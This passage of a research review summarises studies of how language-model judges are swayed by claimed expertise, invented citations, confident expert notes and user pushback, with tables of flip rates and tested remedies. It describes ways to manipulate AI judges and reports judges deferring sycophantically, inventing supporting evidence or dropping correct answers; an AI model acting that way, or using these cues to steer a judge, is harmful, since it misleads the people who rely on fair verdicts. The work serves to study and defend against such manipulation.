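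The preference for human authors was often stronger on stories than on factual answers. GPT-4o's shift between the "human" and "language model" labels was 6 points on factual answers and 16 on stories. Across the six judges, the shift on stories ranged from 7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 45 for Gemma 3 27B. The quality of a story is harder to determine than the accuracy of an explanation, so judges may rely more on the label for stories.

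The judges rarely mentioned these labels in their reasons. They never did in the 2025 paper. In the 2026 paper, the labels for human, machine and unknown authors appeared in at most 2% of reasons, and the expert label in none. The reasons instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness. A brief reason can omit a label without concealment, but anyone who checked for bias by reading the reasons would have missed it.

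However, when the labels described authors as "educated" or "uneducated", Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 76% of its reasons on factual questions and Gemma in 58%. On stories, those rates fell to 13% and 6.5%, even though Qwen's verdicts shifted by 74 points. An education label is closer to the homeowner's claim than a "human" or "machine" label is, but a judge that prefers the educated author may be penalising the uneducated one rather than rewarding the educated one.

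Differences between experts seem to matter less. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) varied the university of an expert witness and asked models to rate the likelihood of a death sentence on a ten-point scale. Three models gave ratings 0.3 to 0.6 points higher when the witness came from a state university rather than an Ivy League one. In earlier research, people's ratings differed by about 1.5 points in the same direction. Both witnesses were experts, so the study shows little about whether a model would treat an expert differently from a layperson.

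### Credentials and citations placed inside the work

Effects are generally smaller when the cue is inside the work the judge is grading. Hwang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "A mathematics expert validated this response thoroughly" into faulty maths solutions, which the judges scored from 0 to 5. The average increase they report, 2.49%, covers only the 18 of 24 combinations of judge and benchmark in which the score rose. Over all 24, the average increase is about 1.5%, or roughly a twentieth of a point. GPT-4o gave lower scores on five of the six benchmarks. In a pairwise test with another judge, the sentence raised a solution's win rate from 36% to 41%.

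Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested something closer to claimed expertise. They took correct and incorrect solutions to beginners' programming problems and added comments at the top, where a judge would presumably take them to be the programmer's own. Each judge reasoned through the code and decided whether it was correct, without running it.

A comment like "This code is written by an expert developer" had little consistent effect. Across four programming languages, it changed GPT-4o's acceptance rate by −0.1 to +4.1 percentage points for correct programs and raised it by 0.8 to 4.3 points for wrong ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted slightly fewer correct programs in three of the four languages.

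Two other kinds of comment had clearer effects. The comment "Correct code" raised Llama-3.1-70B's acceptance of correct Python programs by 34.3 points and of wrong ones by 25.4. With GPT-4o, it raised acceptance by 5 to 12 points. Comments that presented the author as a beginner changed accuracy by 5.6 points on average, nearly always because the judge rejected more programs. Presenting the author as a beginner therefore hurt a program more than presenting the author as an expert helped it, and both had less effect than asserting that the program worked.

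Xu and colleagues found a similar imbalance on a 1-to-10 scale. With Llama-3.1-8B as judge, putting "GPT-4:" before an answer raised its average score by about 0.01 points, but "GPT-2:", the name of a much older model, lowered it by 0.38. Inserting a plausible academic citation raised the score by about 0.02, and the unfavourable version of the citation cue lowered it by 0.79. Across all seven judges and a range of cues, favourable cues added between 0.02 and 0.24 points on average, and unfavourable ones subtracted between 0.36 and 0.94.

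If this holds in disputes, the homeowner might gain little from being an engineer, but a contractor who admitted to being new to roofing could lose a lot. Removing only boastful credentials would then leave in admissions of inexperience, which would do more damage.

An average effect near zero can still include many changed verdicts. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reports that an invented citation on the worse of two answers changed between 9 and 32 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, depending on the judge. By the paper's standard, both judges from 2024 and three of the five from 2026 were biased. A fake citation can make one judge more likely to choose an answer and another less likely, and the same judge may react differently to different citations.

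### Authority roles in a discussion

Judges can also deliberate with other models before they decide. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, had two agents discuss which of two texts was better. One agent had the role "General Public", and the other had a role with one of three kinds of authority, taken from a classic theory in social psychology:

- Legitimate authority comes from formal position (judge, foreman, management).
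- Referent authority comes from respect or personal appeal (supervisor, leader, mentor).
- Expert authority comes from knowledge or skill (specialist, expert, attorney).

The agents took 12 turns in total. The researchers recorded how often the public agent agreed with the authority's first verdict, both before hearing it and later in the discussion. With GPT-4o on a set of 80 examples, agreement rose by about 7 or 8 points for expert and referent roles after four turns, and by less than 3 for legitimate roles. In a set of this size, 7.5 points is six examples.

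A second experiment makes these increases harder to interpret. Choi and colleagues first recorded discussions between two public agents, then changed only the second agent's role and kept the words the same. On the same 80 examples, agreement between two public agents also rose by 7.5 points, from 91.3% to 98.8%, with no authority present. A rise in agreement during a discussion therefore does not, by itself, indicate deference.

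Initial agreement changed most with the role. The two agents' first verdicts matched 91.3% of the time when both were members of the public, but only 65.0% of the time when the second was an expert. Choi and colleagues infer that an agent in an authority role keeps to its own view, while an ordinary agent readily goes along with others. Part of the difference may instead come from ties. In the free discussions, GPT-4o's authority agents declared a tie in 12% to 45% of cases, and a tie counts as disagreement if the other agent picked a winner. When the authority declared a tie, the public agent generally moved away from that position.

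These results are as much about how a role affects the agent that has it as about how it affects the listener. They would matter if AI agents argued the leak dispute for the two parties, because telling an agent that it is an expert could make it less willing to concede a point.

### Why the effects differ in size

A physician's endorsement of a wrong answer lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 36 points, while the comment about an expert developer barely affected most judges. Four differences between the studies probably explain much of the gap.

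One difference between the studies is how well the model could answer without the cue. On MedQA, DeepSeek-R1 had to answer from memory and was wrong almost half the time. Mammen and colleagues were somewhat surprised that endorsements changed the most answers in algebra, the most objective subject. But the models answered only 18% to 36% of those questions correctly, and guessing among the five options would give 20%. A model that is close to guessing has little basis for rejecting an answer that a professor endorses. By comparison, Moon and colleagues gave their judges the whole program, and Hwang and colleagues gave theirs the worked solution.

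Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, tested models on yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and contracts, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. In their best-controlled test, another assistant argued in two sentences for the opposite of the model's first answer. The argument was identical whether or not the prompt described that assistant as a specialist. The specialist label had a small but real effect, raising the share of reversed answers by 4.4 to 5.6 points in three older commercial models. In a less tightly controlled test, adding an argument to a specialist's bare disagreement raised reversals by 12.7 to 35.6 points.

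The cue's placement and wording also matter. An endorsement such as "A physician thinks the answer is B" names the desired answer right after the question. "This code is written by an expert developer" comes before a long program, and the judge must infer from it that the program works. Moon and colleagues found a much larger effect for "correct code", which suggests that naming the desired verdict accounts for much of a cue's effect. The claimed expertise matters too, since a first-year student's endorsement also named an answer but had much less effect than a physician's.

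Newer models may be less sensitive to labels. In Tang and Lin's test of identical arguments on four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, the specialist label raised reversals by 2.0 points on average, an effect too small to detect in any single model. But any such improvement doesn't extend to every form of authority, since the recent judges that changed their verdicts over invented citations were still swayed by one. Access to evidence isn't a complete defence either, because a false note from an expert pre-screener could make one of Brown and colleagues' tool-using judges reverse a correct verdict.

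Finally, most of these models were shown only one side. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) showed models answers from peers, then had them answer questions designed to attract common misconceptions. A classifier estimated the probability that each reply endorsed a falsehood. When every peer was wrong, labelling them as authorities raised the average probability from 0.255 to 0.397. When some peers were right and others wrong, the label made almost no difference (0.178 without it, 0.171 with it). A judge in the leak dispute always has the contractor's account as well as the homeowner's, so it may give less weight to the homeowner's credentials than a model that is shown only experts who agree.

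## Assertion, source and decisiveness tested separately

Suppose a judge receives a note that reads, "An expert has confirmed that this work is definitely incomplete." The judge could be swayed by the claim itself, its attribution to an expert or its certain wording. To separate these effects, Brown and colleagues varied one part of such a note at a time. Their judges could also inspect the work, so they had less need to rely on the note.

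### Judges with the means to check

The judges assessed AI agents' attempts at practical tasks. Each judge received a log of the agent's actions, along with tools for running code, querying databases and opening files. The tasks came from five datasets covering database work, file organisation, web research, command-line work and repairs to real software. Automatic checks independently established whether each attempt had succeeded.

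Each judge ruled on about 980 attempts without a note, then ruled on them again with one. The note said, without giving reasons, that a domain expert had already reviewed the attempt and had "determined with confidence" the opposite of the judge's first verdict. The table gives harmful flips as a share of the first verdicts that were correct, and helpful flips as a share of those that were wrong.

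| Judge | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Accuracy without note | Accuracy with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 76.3% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 74.7% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 72.1% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 70.5% | 62.8% |

The paper's main result is that the note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. This matches Opus's average when all five datasets are weighted equally; the table gives 38% because it pools the cases. Rates on single datasets vary much more. The note overturned 36 of Qwen3's 47 correct verdicts on database tasks (77%), but only 10 of Sonnet's 393 on software repairs (3%). Sonnet had also written those repairs, which may have made it less likely to reject them.

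Opus was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with it. All four judges followed the note more often when it was right than when it was wrong. They may have found evidence that supported it or been less sure of the verdicts they had got wrong.

The accuracy figures are for an unusually inaccurate expert. The note always contradicted the judge, so it was right only when the judge had been wrong, which was in 24% to 29% of cases. A real reviewer should be right far more often.

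### Changing one part of the note

To find out which part of the note mattered, Brown and colleagues used only Sonnet and a finer measure than pass or fail. Sonnet read logs of failed attempts and went through a list of seven or nine types of error, marking each as present or absent. The note named the errors on the list. If Sonnet marked *u* of the *K* types without the note and *c* with it, then:

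effect = (*c* − *u*) / (*K* − *u*)

For example, if the list has nine error types and the judge marks three without the note and six with it, the note has added three of the remaining six, an effect of 50%. An effect of 100% would mean the judge marked every remaining error. The measure shows how much the note changed the judge's marking, but not whether the extra errors were really there.

| Part varied | Version of the note | Effect (%) |
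|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Statement that an expert's review found the errors | 65.2 |
| | Instruction to treat the errors as an expert's finding | 46.2 |
| | Statement that an expert flagged the errors and someone should verify them | 21.6 |
| | Instruction to verify the errors an expert flagged | 23.9 |
| Source | Domain expert | 79.8 |
| | Reviewer | 68.5 |
| | No source | 61.9 |
| | Automated checker | 53.5 |
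| | Earlier model judge | 38.1 |
| Certainty | "definitely" | 62.4 |
| | "likely" | 40.9 |
| | "appears" | 35.3 |
| | "might" (worded as "possibly") | 21.9 |

Asserting that the errors were present had two to three times the effect of asking the judge to check for them. But the requests to check still included the claim that an expert had flagged the errors, so they weren't neutral. The gap could come from the weaker claim, the reminder to verify it, or both.

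The source mattered less. A note with no source had an effect of 61.9%, and naming an expert added about 18 points. Attributing the finding to a machine made the note less persuasive than giving no source, whereas Marioriyad and colleagues had found that unknown authors ranked below language models. Small differences in wording may also have mattered. Two notes that both reported an expert's finding had effects of 65.2% and 79.8%, a difference nearly as large as the one between naming an expert and giving no source.

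All four certainty versions of the note named an automated checker as the source. The source comparison includes a nearly identical note with no marker of certainty, which scored 53.5%. Compared with that note, "definitely" added about 9 points and "possibly" took away about 32. Hedging mattered more than boosting, as it had in EMBER, but here the booster helped slightly instead of hurting. A rewriting model that deleted "definitely" would therefore remove only about a seventh of the note's effect, while deleting "possibly" would more than double it.

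A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as a placebo of the same length. Choi and colleagues similarly found that, in discussions between agents, an authority influenced the other agent only after stating a clear position. The homeowner's twenty years of experience might therefore matter only because it supports an accusation against the contractor. A rewriting model could delete the mention of experience, but it could hardly delete the accusation, because that is the homeowner's whole case.

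### Weaker notes, placement and direction

Brown and colleagues also gave all four judges a much weaker note, whose writer said they had "only skimmed this quickly" and thought the agent "might not have fully completed the task". On average across all combinations of judge and dataset, this note overturned 11% of correct verdicts, compared with 31% for the confident expert's note. Its rate ranged from 7% for Sonnet to 14% for Qwen3.

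Some of those flips may be due to chance. Each verdict was the majority of three runs, which reduces random variation but doesn't eliminate it. If a judge gets a particular case right 80% of the time, the majority of three runs will be wrong about 10% of the time. Most cases are probably more stable than that, but a second set of runs without a note would have shown how much of the 11% was due to the note. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of hedging, because the weak note also left out the expert and included an admission that the review was careless.

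The error-marking results depended heavily on where the note was placed. The strongest note had an effect of 77% in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before its task. At the end of the log, it had an effect of 66% as a message from the user and 43% as a message from the agent. Repeating it 25 times throughout the log was no more effective than including it once. A party's statement would normally be among the materials under review, not in the judge's instructions, so the system-prompt figures may overstate what a party could achieve.

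On four of the five datasets, the judges were more easily persuaded to fail good work than to pass bad work. In web research, notes alleging failure overturned 53% of correct verdicts, while notes alleging success overturned 14%. The pattern was reversed for software repairs, where notes alleging failure overturned 21% and notes alleging success overturned 36%.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found that false reassurance did more damage than false alarms. They asked models whether pieces of code had security vulnerabilities, and supplied notes like those from an automatic code analyser. Some notes falsely reported that a missing safety check was present, and others that an existing check was missing. False assurances lowered the share of real vulnerabilities that models caught by as much as 19 percentage points, compared with true notes on the same parts of the code. False alarms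 did not significantly lower accuracy in any of eleven model configurations, and raised it in two. Liu and Gao suggest that a model given a false alarm looks for the check and finds it, while a model given a false assurance has a reason to stop looking.

The two results may differ because Liu and Gao's alarms were specific, and a judge can easily test a warning that a particular line lacks a check. The expert in Brown and colleagues' note said only that some requirements were unmet, and a judge can nearly always find something debatable in a long piece of work. If that is the reason, a judge may find an expert's vague verdict harder to resist than a precise one.

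### How the judges went wrong

Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models compare each judge's reasoning with and without the note, and assign every harmful flip to one of three types:

- Over-trust: the judge reached the correct conclusion, then reversed it to agree with the note.
- Hallucination: the judge invented evidence or a requirement that supported the note.
- Under-investigation: the judge searched less thoroughly and stopped at the first sign that the note was right.

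Over-trust accounted for 75% of Opus's harmful flips and 67% of Sonnet's, while the open-weight models' failures were more mixed. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the work with a confidence of 0.99. With the note, it made the same checks and acknowledged that the evidence strongly indicated success, but it then wrote, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence," and failed the work. The judge already had enough evidence to pass the work, so more would not have helped.

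Some cases of over-trust are less clear. Another agent had described a museum's erhu, a Chinese fiddle, as a huqin, the wider family of instruments. The judge usually accepted this as close enough when there was no note, but with the note it found the same facts and called the description incorrect. Brown and colleagues count this as over-trust too, but the judge had applied a stricter standard to a borderline answer, which is less clearly an error than ignoring a successful check.

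Three people independently classified 97 harmful flips on whether the task had succeeded. The majority label was over-trust for 73% of them, under-investigation for 18% and hallucination for 9%. The model panel had chosen hallucination 26 times, compared with 9 for the human majority, so the panel's figures probably understate over-trust.

Longer investigations did not reliably protect the judges from harmful flips either. For Opus and Sonnet, harmful flips were somewhat more common in longer investigations (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23), while for the two open-weight models they were less common. The correlations don't show that checking made the Claude models easier to mislead, because nobody controlled how long they investigated, and a difficult case could cause both a longer search and a less stable verdict.

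Even when no expert is involved, models can fail to act on what they recognise. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave judges claims with evidence on both sides and allowed them to answer "conflicting". On 150 claims labelled "conflicting" in the dataset, four judges still chose a side between 21% and 48% of the time. When Xu asked in a fresh prompt whether the evidence was two-sided, two of the judges recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases where they had chosen a side. An expert's note may therefore exploit an existing gap between a judge's findings and its verdict.

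### Four remedies

Brown and colleagues tested four ways to make Sonnet less deferential:

- A guard instruction warned that any earlier review might be unreliable or adversarial, and told the judge to reach its own conclusion.
- An evidence checklist made the judge list the task's requirements and cite an observation for each.
- A learned skill gave the judge about a page of advice on verification, drawn from its own past runs.
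- A sufficiency gate had a second pass review each "fail" verdict and overturn it if it cited no specific failure.

| Remedy | Harmful flips, before and after | Helpful flips, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Guard instruction | 18% → 5% | 30% → 12% |
| Evidence checklist | 18% → 16% | 30% → 19% |
| Learned skill | 18% → 8% | 30% → 13% |
| Sufficiency gate | 18% → 16% | 30% → 29% |

The starting rates don't match the pooled 11% and 33% for Sonnet in the first table, so the changes are more informative than the rates themselves. The checklist did little to prevent harmful flips, which fits the diagnosis of over-trust, because the judge already had the evidence and had often cited it. The simplest remedy, a one-line instruction, worked best.

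Brown and colleagues emphasise that the most effective remedies removed even more of the helpful flips than of the harmful ones. For the guard instruction, that is true in percentage points (18 against 13), but the rates apply to groups of different sizes. Without a note, Sonnet judges about 75 of 100 attempts correctly. The guard instruction would preserve about ten of those correct verdicts and prevent four or five corrections. That is a good trade when the expert always contradicts the judge and is usually wrong, but it might be a bad one with a competent expert.

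The lost corrections also differ in value. Across the four judges, about a third of helpful flips came from a new, decisive check. In one, a website had blocked access to a list of films, and without the note, the judge assumed the agent had described the list correctly. After reading the note, it found an archived copy and saw that one of the films was missing. In 29% of helpful flips, the judge just deferred to a note that happened to be right, and in the remaining 38% it reinterpreted evidence it already had.

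Brown and colleagues wrote the guard instruction knowing what kind of note it had to resist, so they consider its result optimistic. Liu and Gao show that such gains can shrink on new cases. Their best instruction, to treat assurances as claims to verify, raised accuracy under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the cases they had used to select it. On new cases, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, which could have been chance.

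A separate verification step was more dependable. One call to the model checked each claim in the notes against the code, and a second call gave the verdict with the refuted claims marked. In a test planned in advance on 300 new pairs of functions, this raised one model's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which was not statistically significant. The method works only when there is evidence to check the claims against. A judge could check the homeowner's account against photographs of the flashing, but it could not check a bare claim that any competent inspector would agree.

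### How far the results extend

The comparison of assertion, source and certainty used only Sonnet, which had the lowest harmful flip rate of the four judges. Other judges may weigh the parts of a note quite differently. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) had models choose between two sources that disagreed, one of which had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of its last eight. Swapping the two records shifted the choices of Qwen3.8-27B by 0 percentage points, those of Claude Opus 4.7 by 33 and those of GPT-6 Sol by 100. All three could identify the source with the better record at least about 99% of the time, so they differed in how they used the information. The order of the effects that Brown and colleagues found may hold for other judges, but there is little reason to expect effects of the same size.

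How the facts are presented also matters. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts for Qwen3.5-27B just before it decided, the effect of exchanging the records rose from 1 to 26 points. When they organised those facts and added a rule for weighing evidence, it rose to 64. The records hardly affected a smaller model's decisions under any of these conditions.

Brown and colleagues' main note is also deliberately blunt. It states an expert's verdict in one sentence and gives no reasons. Few real notes would do this, and a judge might treat a more natural comment quite differently. The weak note suggests that subtler notes have less effect, but it is a single example.

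The largest difference from a dispute is that the note came from a supposed reviewer with no evident interest in the outcome, whereas the homeowner wants to win. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models discount a speaker who has something to gain. Its short scenarios about finance, property and medicine varied how close the speaker was to the listener and how much the speaker would earn from a recommendation. Models without extended reasoning adjusted their trust much as people do (correlations above 0.9).

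The language models did far worse with 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos. Their judgments of product quality had a correlation below 0.2 with those of a rational model of how a listener should respond to such motives. Prompting the language models to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives substantially improved the match. A judge would probably allow for the homeowner's interest if it read only the two statements about the leak, but it might overlook that interest in a long file of invoices, photographs and letters.

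## Pushback after an answer or verdict

Suppose the judge decides the leak dispute for the contractor, and the homeowner replies, "You have got this wrong. The flashing caused the leak." This pushback has two parts. "You have got this wrong" is the stance, the act of disagreeing. "The flashing caused the leak" is the payload, the alternative answer the challenger supplies. Either part can appear alone. "Are you sure?" has no payload, and a follow-up can state another answer without openly disagreeing.

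Most experiments on pushback use models that answer questions themselves, so there is less evidence about judges.

### Disagreement with and without an alternative answer

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested stance and payload separately. A model answered 200 trivia questions, and Tran then continued each conversation with one of several follow-up messages. The first answers were the same in every condition, so any difference came from the follow-up. The main model, Qwen2.5-7B, first got 119 questions right and 81 wrong.

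| Follow-up message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Correct answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Request to answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Agreement with the answer | 2 | 8 |
| Challenge with no alternative | 12 | 71 |
| Correct answer, stated plainly | 57 | 10 |
| Challenge plus the correct answer | 65 | 15 |
| Wrong answer, stated plainly | 1 | 77 |
| Challenge plus a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

(Most of the 15 correct answers that the model seems to have lost on being told the correct answer are scoring errors.)

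Tran concludes that the supplied answer, not the stance, changes the model's response. This is a fair description of how errors get corrected, since disagreement alone fixed 12 of the 81 errors and a plain statement of the correct answer fixed 57. Hedging the supplied answer made little difference. "I think it's", followed by the correct answer, turned 29.5% of all the answers from wrong to right, compared with 4.5% for "I think you might be off".

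The conclusion is too strong for answers that were already correct. A challenge that offered no alternative led the model to give up 71 of them, almost as many as a plainly stated wrong answer did. Tran compares this to added randomness, because the challenge makes the model less settled on its answer without pointing it to a new one.

A wrong answer was much less effective when combined with an open challenge, with 30 correct answers lost instead of 77. Perhaps the model defends its answer when accused, but treats a plain statement as information from someone who knows. The messages also differ in wording, which may explain part of the gap.

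Further requests, up to the fifth turn, corrected only two of the 81 errors that remained after the model was first asked to answer again. Neither starting a new conversation nor offering the model the option to abstain corrected any. Supplying the correct answer at that stage still corrected 75% to 95% of them, depending on the phrasing.

Tran also tried evidence in place of bare answers, using sentences retrieved from documents about each question. Across four models, a sentence that contained the answer corrected 67% to 76% of the stubborn errors, and one that lacked it corrected 2% to 12%. Sentences without the answer also made the models get wrong 22% to 70% of the questions they had previously got right. Replying to a verdict with an irrelevant document might therefore still change it.

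### What a rewriter would leave in place

A neutral rewrite of the homeowner's reply might read, "The homeowner maintains that the flashing caused the leak." This removes the insistence but keeps the claim, because the claim is what the homeowner is saying. If Tran's results carry over, the rewrite might not even weaken the challenge, since wrong answers in those results did more damage without the accusation than with it.

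Restyling can do even less about a challenge that contains no claim or argument. "Are you sure?" is still a request to reconsider when put in neutral words, so the only way to protect the judge from it is to withhold it.

The distinction between stance and payload also fails when there are only two possible verdicts. Tran's trivia questions had so many possible answers that "that's wrong" gave no hint of the right one. But when a judge has just ruled for the contractor, "that's wrong" implies that it should have ruled against the contractor.

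The wording of a challenge can greatly affect whether a model changes its answer, even when the proposed answer stays the same. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then challenged each with a different answer from another model. The models adopted the new answer 84.5% of the time when the challenge was just "The answer should be C", and 53.8% of the time when it was "Are you sure? I think the answer is C". They adopted it only 24.1% of the time when a more formal message presented the same bare answer as something to assess.

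Kim and Khashabi attribute the difference to casual, assertive language. But the formal message also included an instruction for the model to consider its own earlier analysis, which could explain much of why that message was less effective. This distinction is useful for a dispute system because the operator writes the text surrounding a party's reply. The operator could add a request to weigh the homeowner's objection against the original reasoning, whether or not anyone had rewritten the objection itself.

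The most persuasive wording, "The answer should be", made the models abandon 92.9% of their wrong answers but also 75.7% of their correct ones.

### Credentials and sources in a challenge

The largest of these studies, *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026), ran 1.2 million trials on five open models. It paired each of 500 medical questions with a plausible false claim. The user made the claim either in the first message, along with the question, or as a challenge after the model had answered correctly. The user claimed one of four roles, in phrases much like the homeowner's ("As a board-certified physician, I can tell you that..."), and cited no source, one invented journal article, or invented clinical guidelines. The table shows how often the models accepted the false claim.

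| | In the first message (%) | As a challenge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 2.01 | 5.05 |
| Nurse | 2.24 | 5.77 |
| Medical student | 2.98 | 8.15 |
| Physician | 2.91 | 9.01 |
| No source | 1.99 | 8.69 |
| One invented article | 2.53 | 6.63 |
| Invented guidelines | 3.08 | 5.67 |
| All trials | 2.53 | 6.99 |

When the false claim came as a challenge, the odds of a model giving in (the number of times it gave in divided by the number of times it didn't) were 2.62 times as high for a claimed physician as for a layperson. The raw rates in the table give a ratio of about 1.9. The published figure is higher because it adjusts for differences between questions and between models. When the claim came in a first message, the adjusted ratio was 1.83.

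However, medical students were more persuasive than nurses in both settings, and two of the five models gave in to students more often than to physicians. Rank may matter less here than whether a role suggests medical training. Similarly, *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models were less likely to dispute a false statement when the user attributed it to a textbook than when the user attributed it to a friend.

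Invented sources made a false claim more persuasive in a first message but less persuasive in a challenge, where the guidelines roughly halved the odds of giving in. Ping and colleagues looked for an explanation in the written reasoning of two of the models. When a source was present, 24.1% of the sentences in that reasoning assessed the user's claim and evidence if the model had already answered, against 18.2% if it had not. A model that has already dealt with the medical question may be able to devote more of its reasoning to the citation. One invented article, however, made Qwen2.5-72B more likely to give in to a challenge (12.6%, against 7.9% with no source).

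In half of the trials, the model's instructions contained the verified answer. This only modestly reduced how often the model gave in to challenges, from 7.8% to 6.3%.

Ping and colleagues found that models gave in 2.8 times as often to a challenge as to a claim in the first message. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark by Aaron Fanous and colleagues that draws on the same collection of medical questions, found the opposite: models gave in more often when the false claim came first. Several differences in design could explain the disagreement:

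- The two rates in Ping and colleagues' study measure different events. A model gives in to a challenge when it drops a correct answer, and to a first message when it endorses a false claim without having taken any position.
- SycEval counts changes in both directions. It calls a change from correct to incorrect regressive and a change from incorrect to correct progressive. Ping and colleagues challenged only correct answers, so their challenges could never produce a correction.
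- SycEval used three closed models, and Ping and colleagues used five open ones. One of the open models, GPT-OSS-120B, showed SycEval's pattern, giving in to 0.8% of first messages and 0.4% of challenges.
- SycEval's rebuttals escalate in four steps, from simple disagreement to an appeal to authority, a justification and finally a citation. Ping and colleagues challenged each answer once.

SycEval's escalation should have made its challenges more effective, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between the two studies. The choice of models and the definition of giving in are more likely explanations, but nobody has varied them one at a time, so neither study shows which setting is riskier in general.

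### The same argument in a conversation and in a comparison

Kim and Khashabi also tested whether an argument is more persuasive as a user's reply than as one of two texts to judge. The argument was the disagreeing model's full reasoning. In one condition, a user presented it as a rebuttal. In the other, the model being tested saw its own answer and the rival answer together and judged which was more accurate.

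On average, the eight models abandoned 45% of their correct answers in conversation and 31% when judging. Seven of them abandoned more in conversation, including Llama-3.3-70B, which abandoned 80% in conversation and 43% as a judge. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, which abandoned 27% in conversation and 36% as a judge.

The models also gave up more of their wrong answers in conversation (66%) than in judging (56%), which largely offset the additional correct answers they gave up. About half of the cases began with a correct answer, and whenever a model was wrong, the rebuttal was right. Under these conditions, accuracy rose by roughly 11 points in conversation and 12 points in judging. Conversation made the models much more willing to change their answers but only slightly worse at choosing when to change them. The same willingness would do more harm if the challengers were less reliable.

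This experiment changed two things at once, because in conversation the argument came from a user and followed the model's answer. Suttle and Lillis compared two forms of one-sided persuasion in their appeal cases. After the judge decided on the facts alone, it received an argument for the other side, either in a fresh prompt or in a conversation that showed its earlier answer. The table gives the share of trials in which each judge changed its view.

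| Judge | Fresh prompt (%) | Conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44 | 75 |
| GPT-5.1 | 17 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 10 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 74 | 46 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93 | 69 |

(Each row is for the higher reasoning setting.)

Suttle and Lillis expected a judge to hold more firmly to a decision it could see. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and Qwen3-32B did, but the Claude models held less firmly. The arguments came from the same advocate in both conditions, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 was persuaded largely by the conversation. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's view, which they trace to training for helpfulness. These appeals have no agreed right answer, so the changes can't be classed as harmful or helpful.

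Two-sided argument largely removes this problem, because there is no single user to agree with. Suttle and Lillis measured how much the choice of advocate affects a judge that hears both sides. If two advocates meet in *n* trials and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of them, then:

persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

The score is 0 if the advocates win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score averaged about 0.10 over all pairs of advocates, so the better advocate won about 60% of the time.

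A low score may mean that a judge decides independently or that it cannot tell good arguments from bad. GPT-5-nano, with minimal reasoning, scored only 0.09 but changed its view in about 80% of the one-sided trials. Its verdict also changed 58% of the time when the parties swapped places, so its low score probably reflects something closer to guessing than to independence.

Kim and Khashabi recommend presenting a correction as a new evaluation in a fresh session. In the leak dispute, a judge that has not seen the earlier verdict would receive both the homeowner's objection and the contractor's response. The Claude results suggest a fresh session could matter far more than restyling the objection.

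### Judges challenged after a verdict

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, tested pushback on judges directly. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both chose the better of two responses to each of 100 prompts. When the researchers repeated the task, 2 of the 200 verdicts changed. When they neutrally asked the judges to reconsider, none changed.

The researchers then challenged each verdict by siding with the other response. Some challenges expressed doubt, some gave reasons, and some said that experts disagreed with the verdict. Overall, 49% of the verdicts changed, rising to 74% when the challenge cited experts. Those challenges also lowered the judges' agreement with human preferences from 67% to 48%. The judges had reported at least 70% confidence in every verdict, so the researchers could not use stated confidence to tell which verdicts would change.

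Challenges changed verdicts more often in closer cases, with 75% changing where the two judges had initially disagreed and 43% where they had agreed. The judges had disagreed on only 17 pairs, but a dispute that reaches adjudication probably resembles those pairs more than the others.

These challenges always opposed the verdict, so Dutta and Moharir ran a second test in which the challenge backed a response chosen independently of the verdict. About half the time, this was the response the judge had already picked. Fewer verdicts changed in this test, with 19.4% changing overall and 31.7% when the challenge cited experts. On balance, the judges did not move towards the response that the challenge backed.

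For the changes to cancel out, the judges must have reversed about 18% of their verdicts when the challenger backed the other response and, oddly, about 21% when the challenger backed the one they had chosen. Some challenges may have been contradictory, saying that experts disagreed with the verdict but naming the response the judge had chosen. If so, the judges sometimes reacted to the claimed disagreement and ignored which response the challenge named. This would fit Tran's finding that a challenge can unsettle an answer without supplying another.

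It does not explain why opposing challenges changed 49% of verdicts in the first test but only about 18% in the second. Neutral reconsideration changed none, so challenges after a verdict clearly affect these judges, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Legal content and rhetorical form

Suttle and Lillis also tested, in several ways, whether advocates won by making better legal points or by presenting them better. Each test gave weak evidence that content matters.

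Every advocate first received a summary of the arguments the lawyers had made in the real case. If stronger advocates won by thinking of better points, giving everyone the same arguments should have narrowed the gap. The gap narrowed for 14 of the 20 judge configurations, but never by a statistically significant amount.

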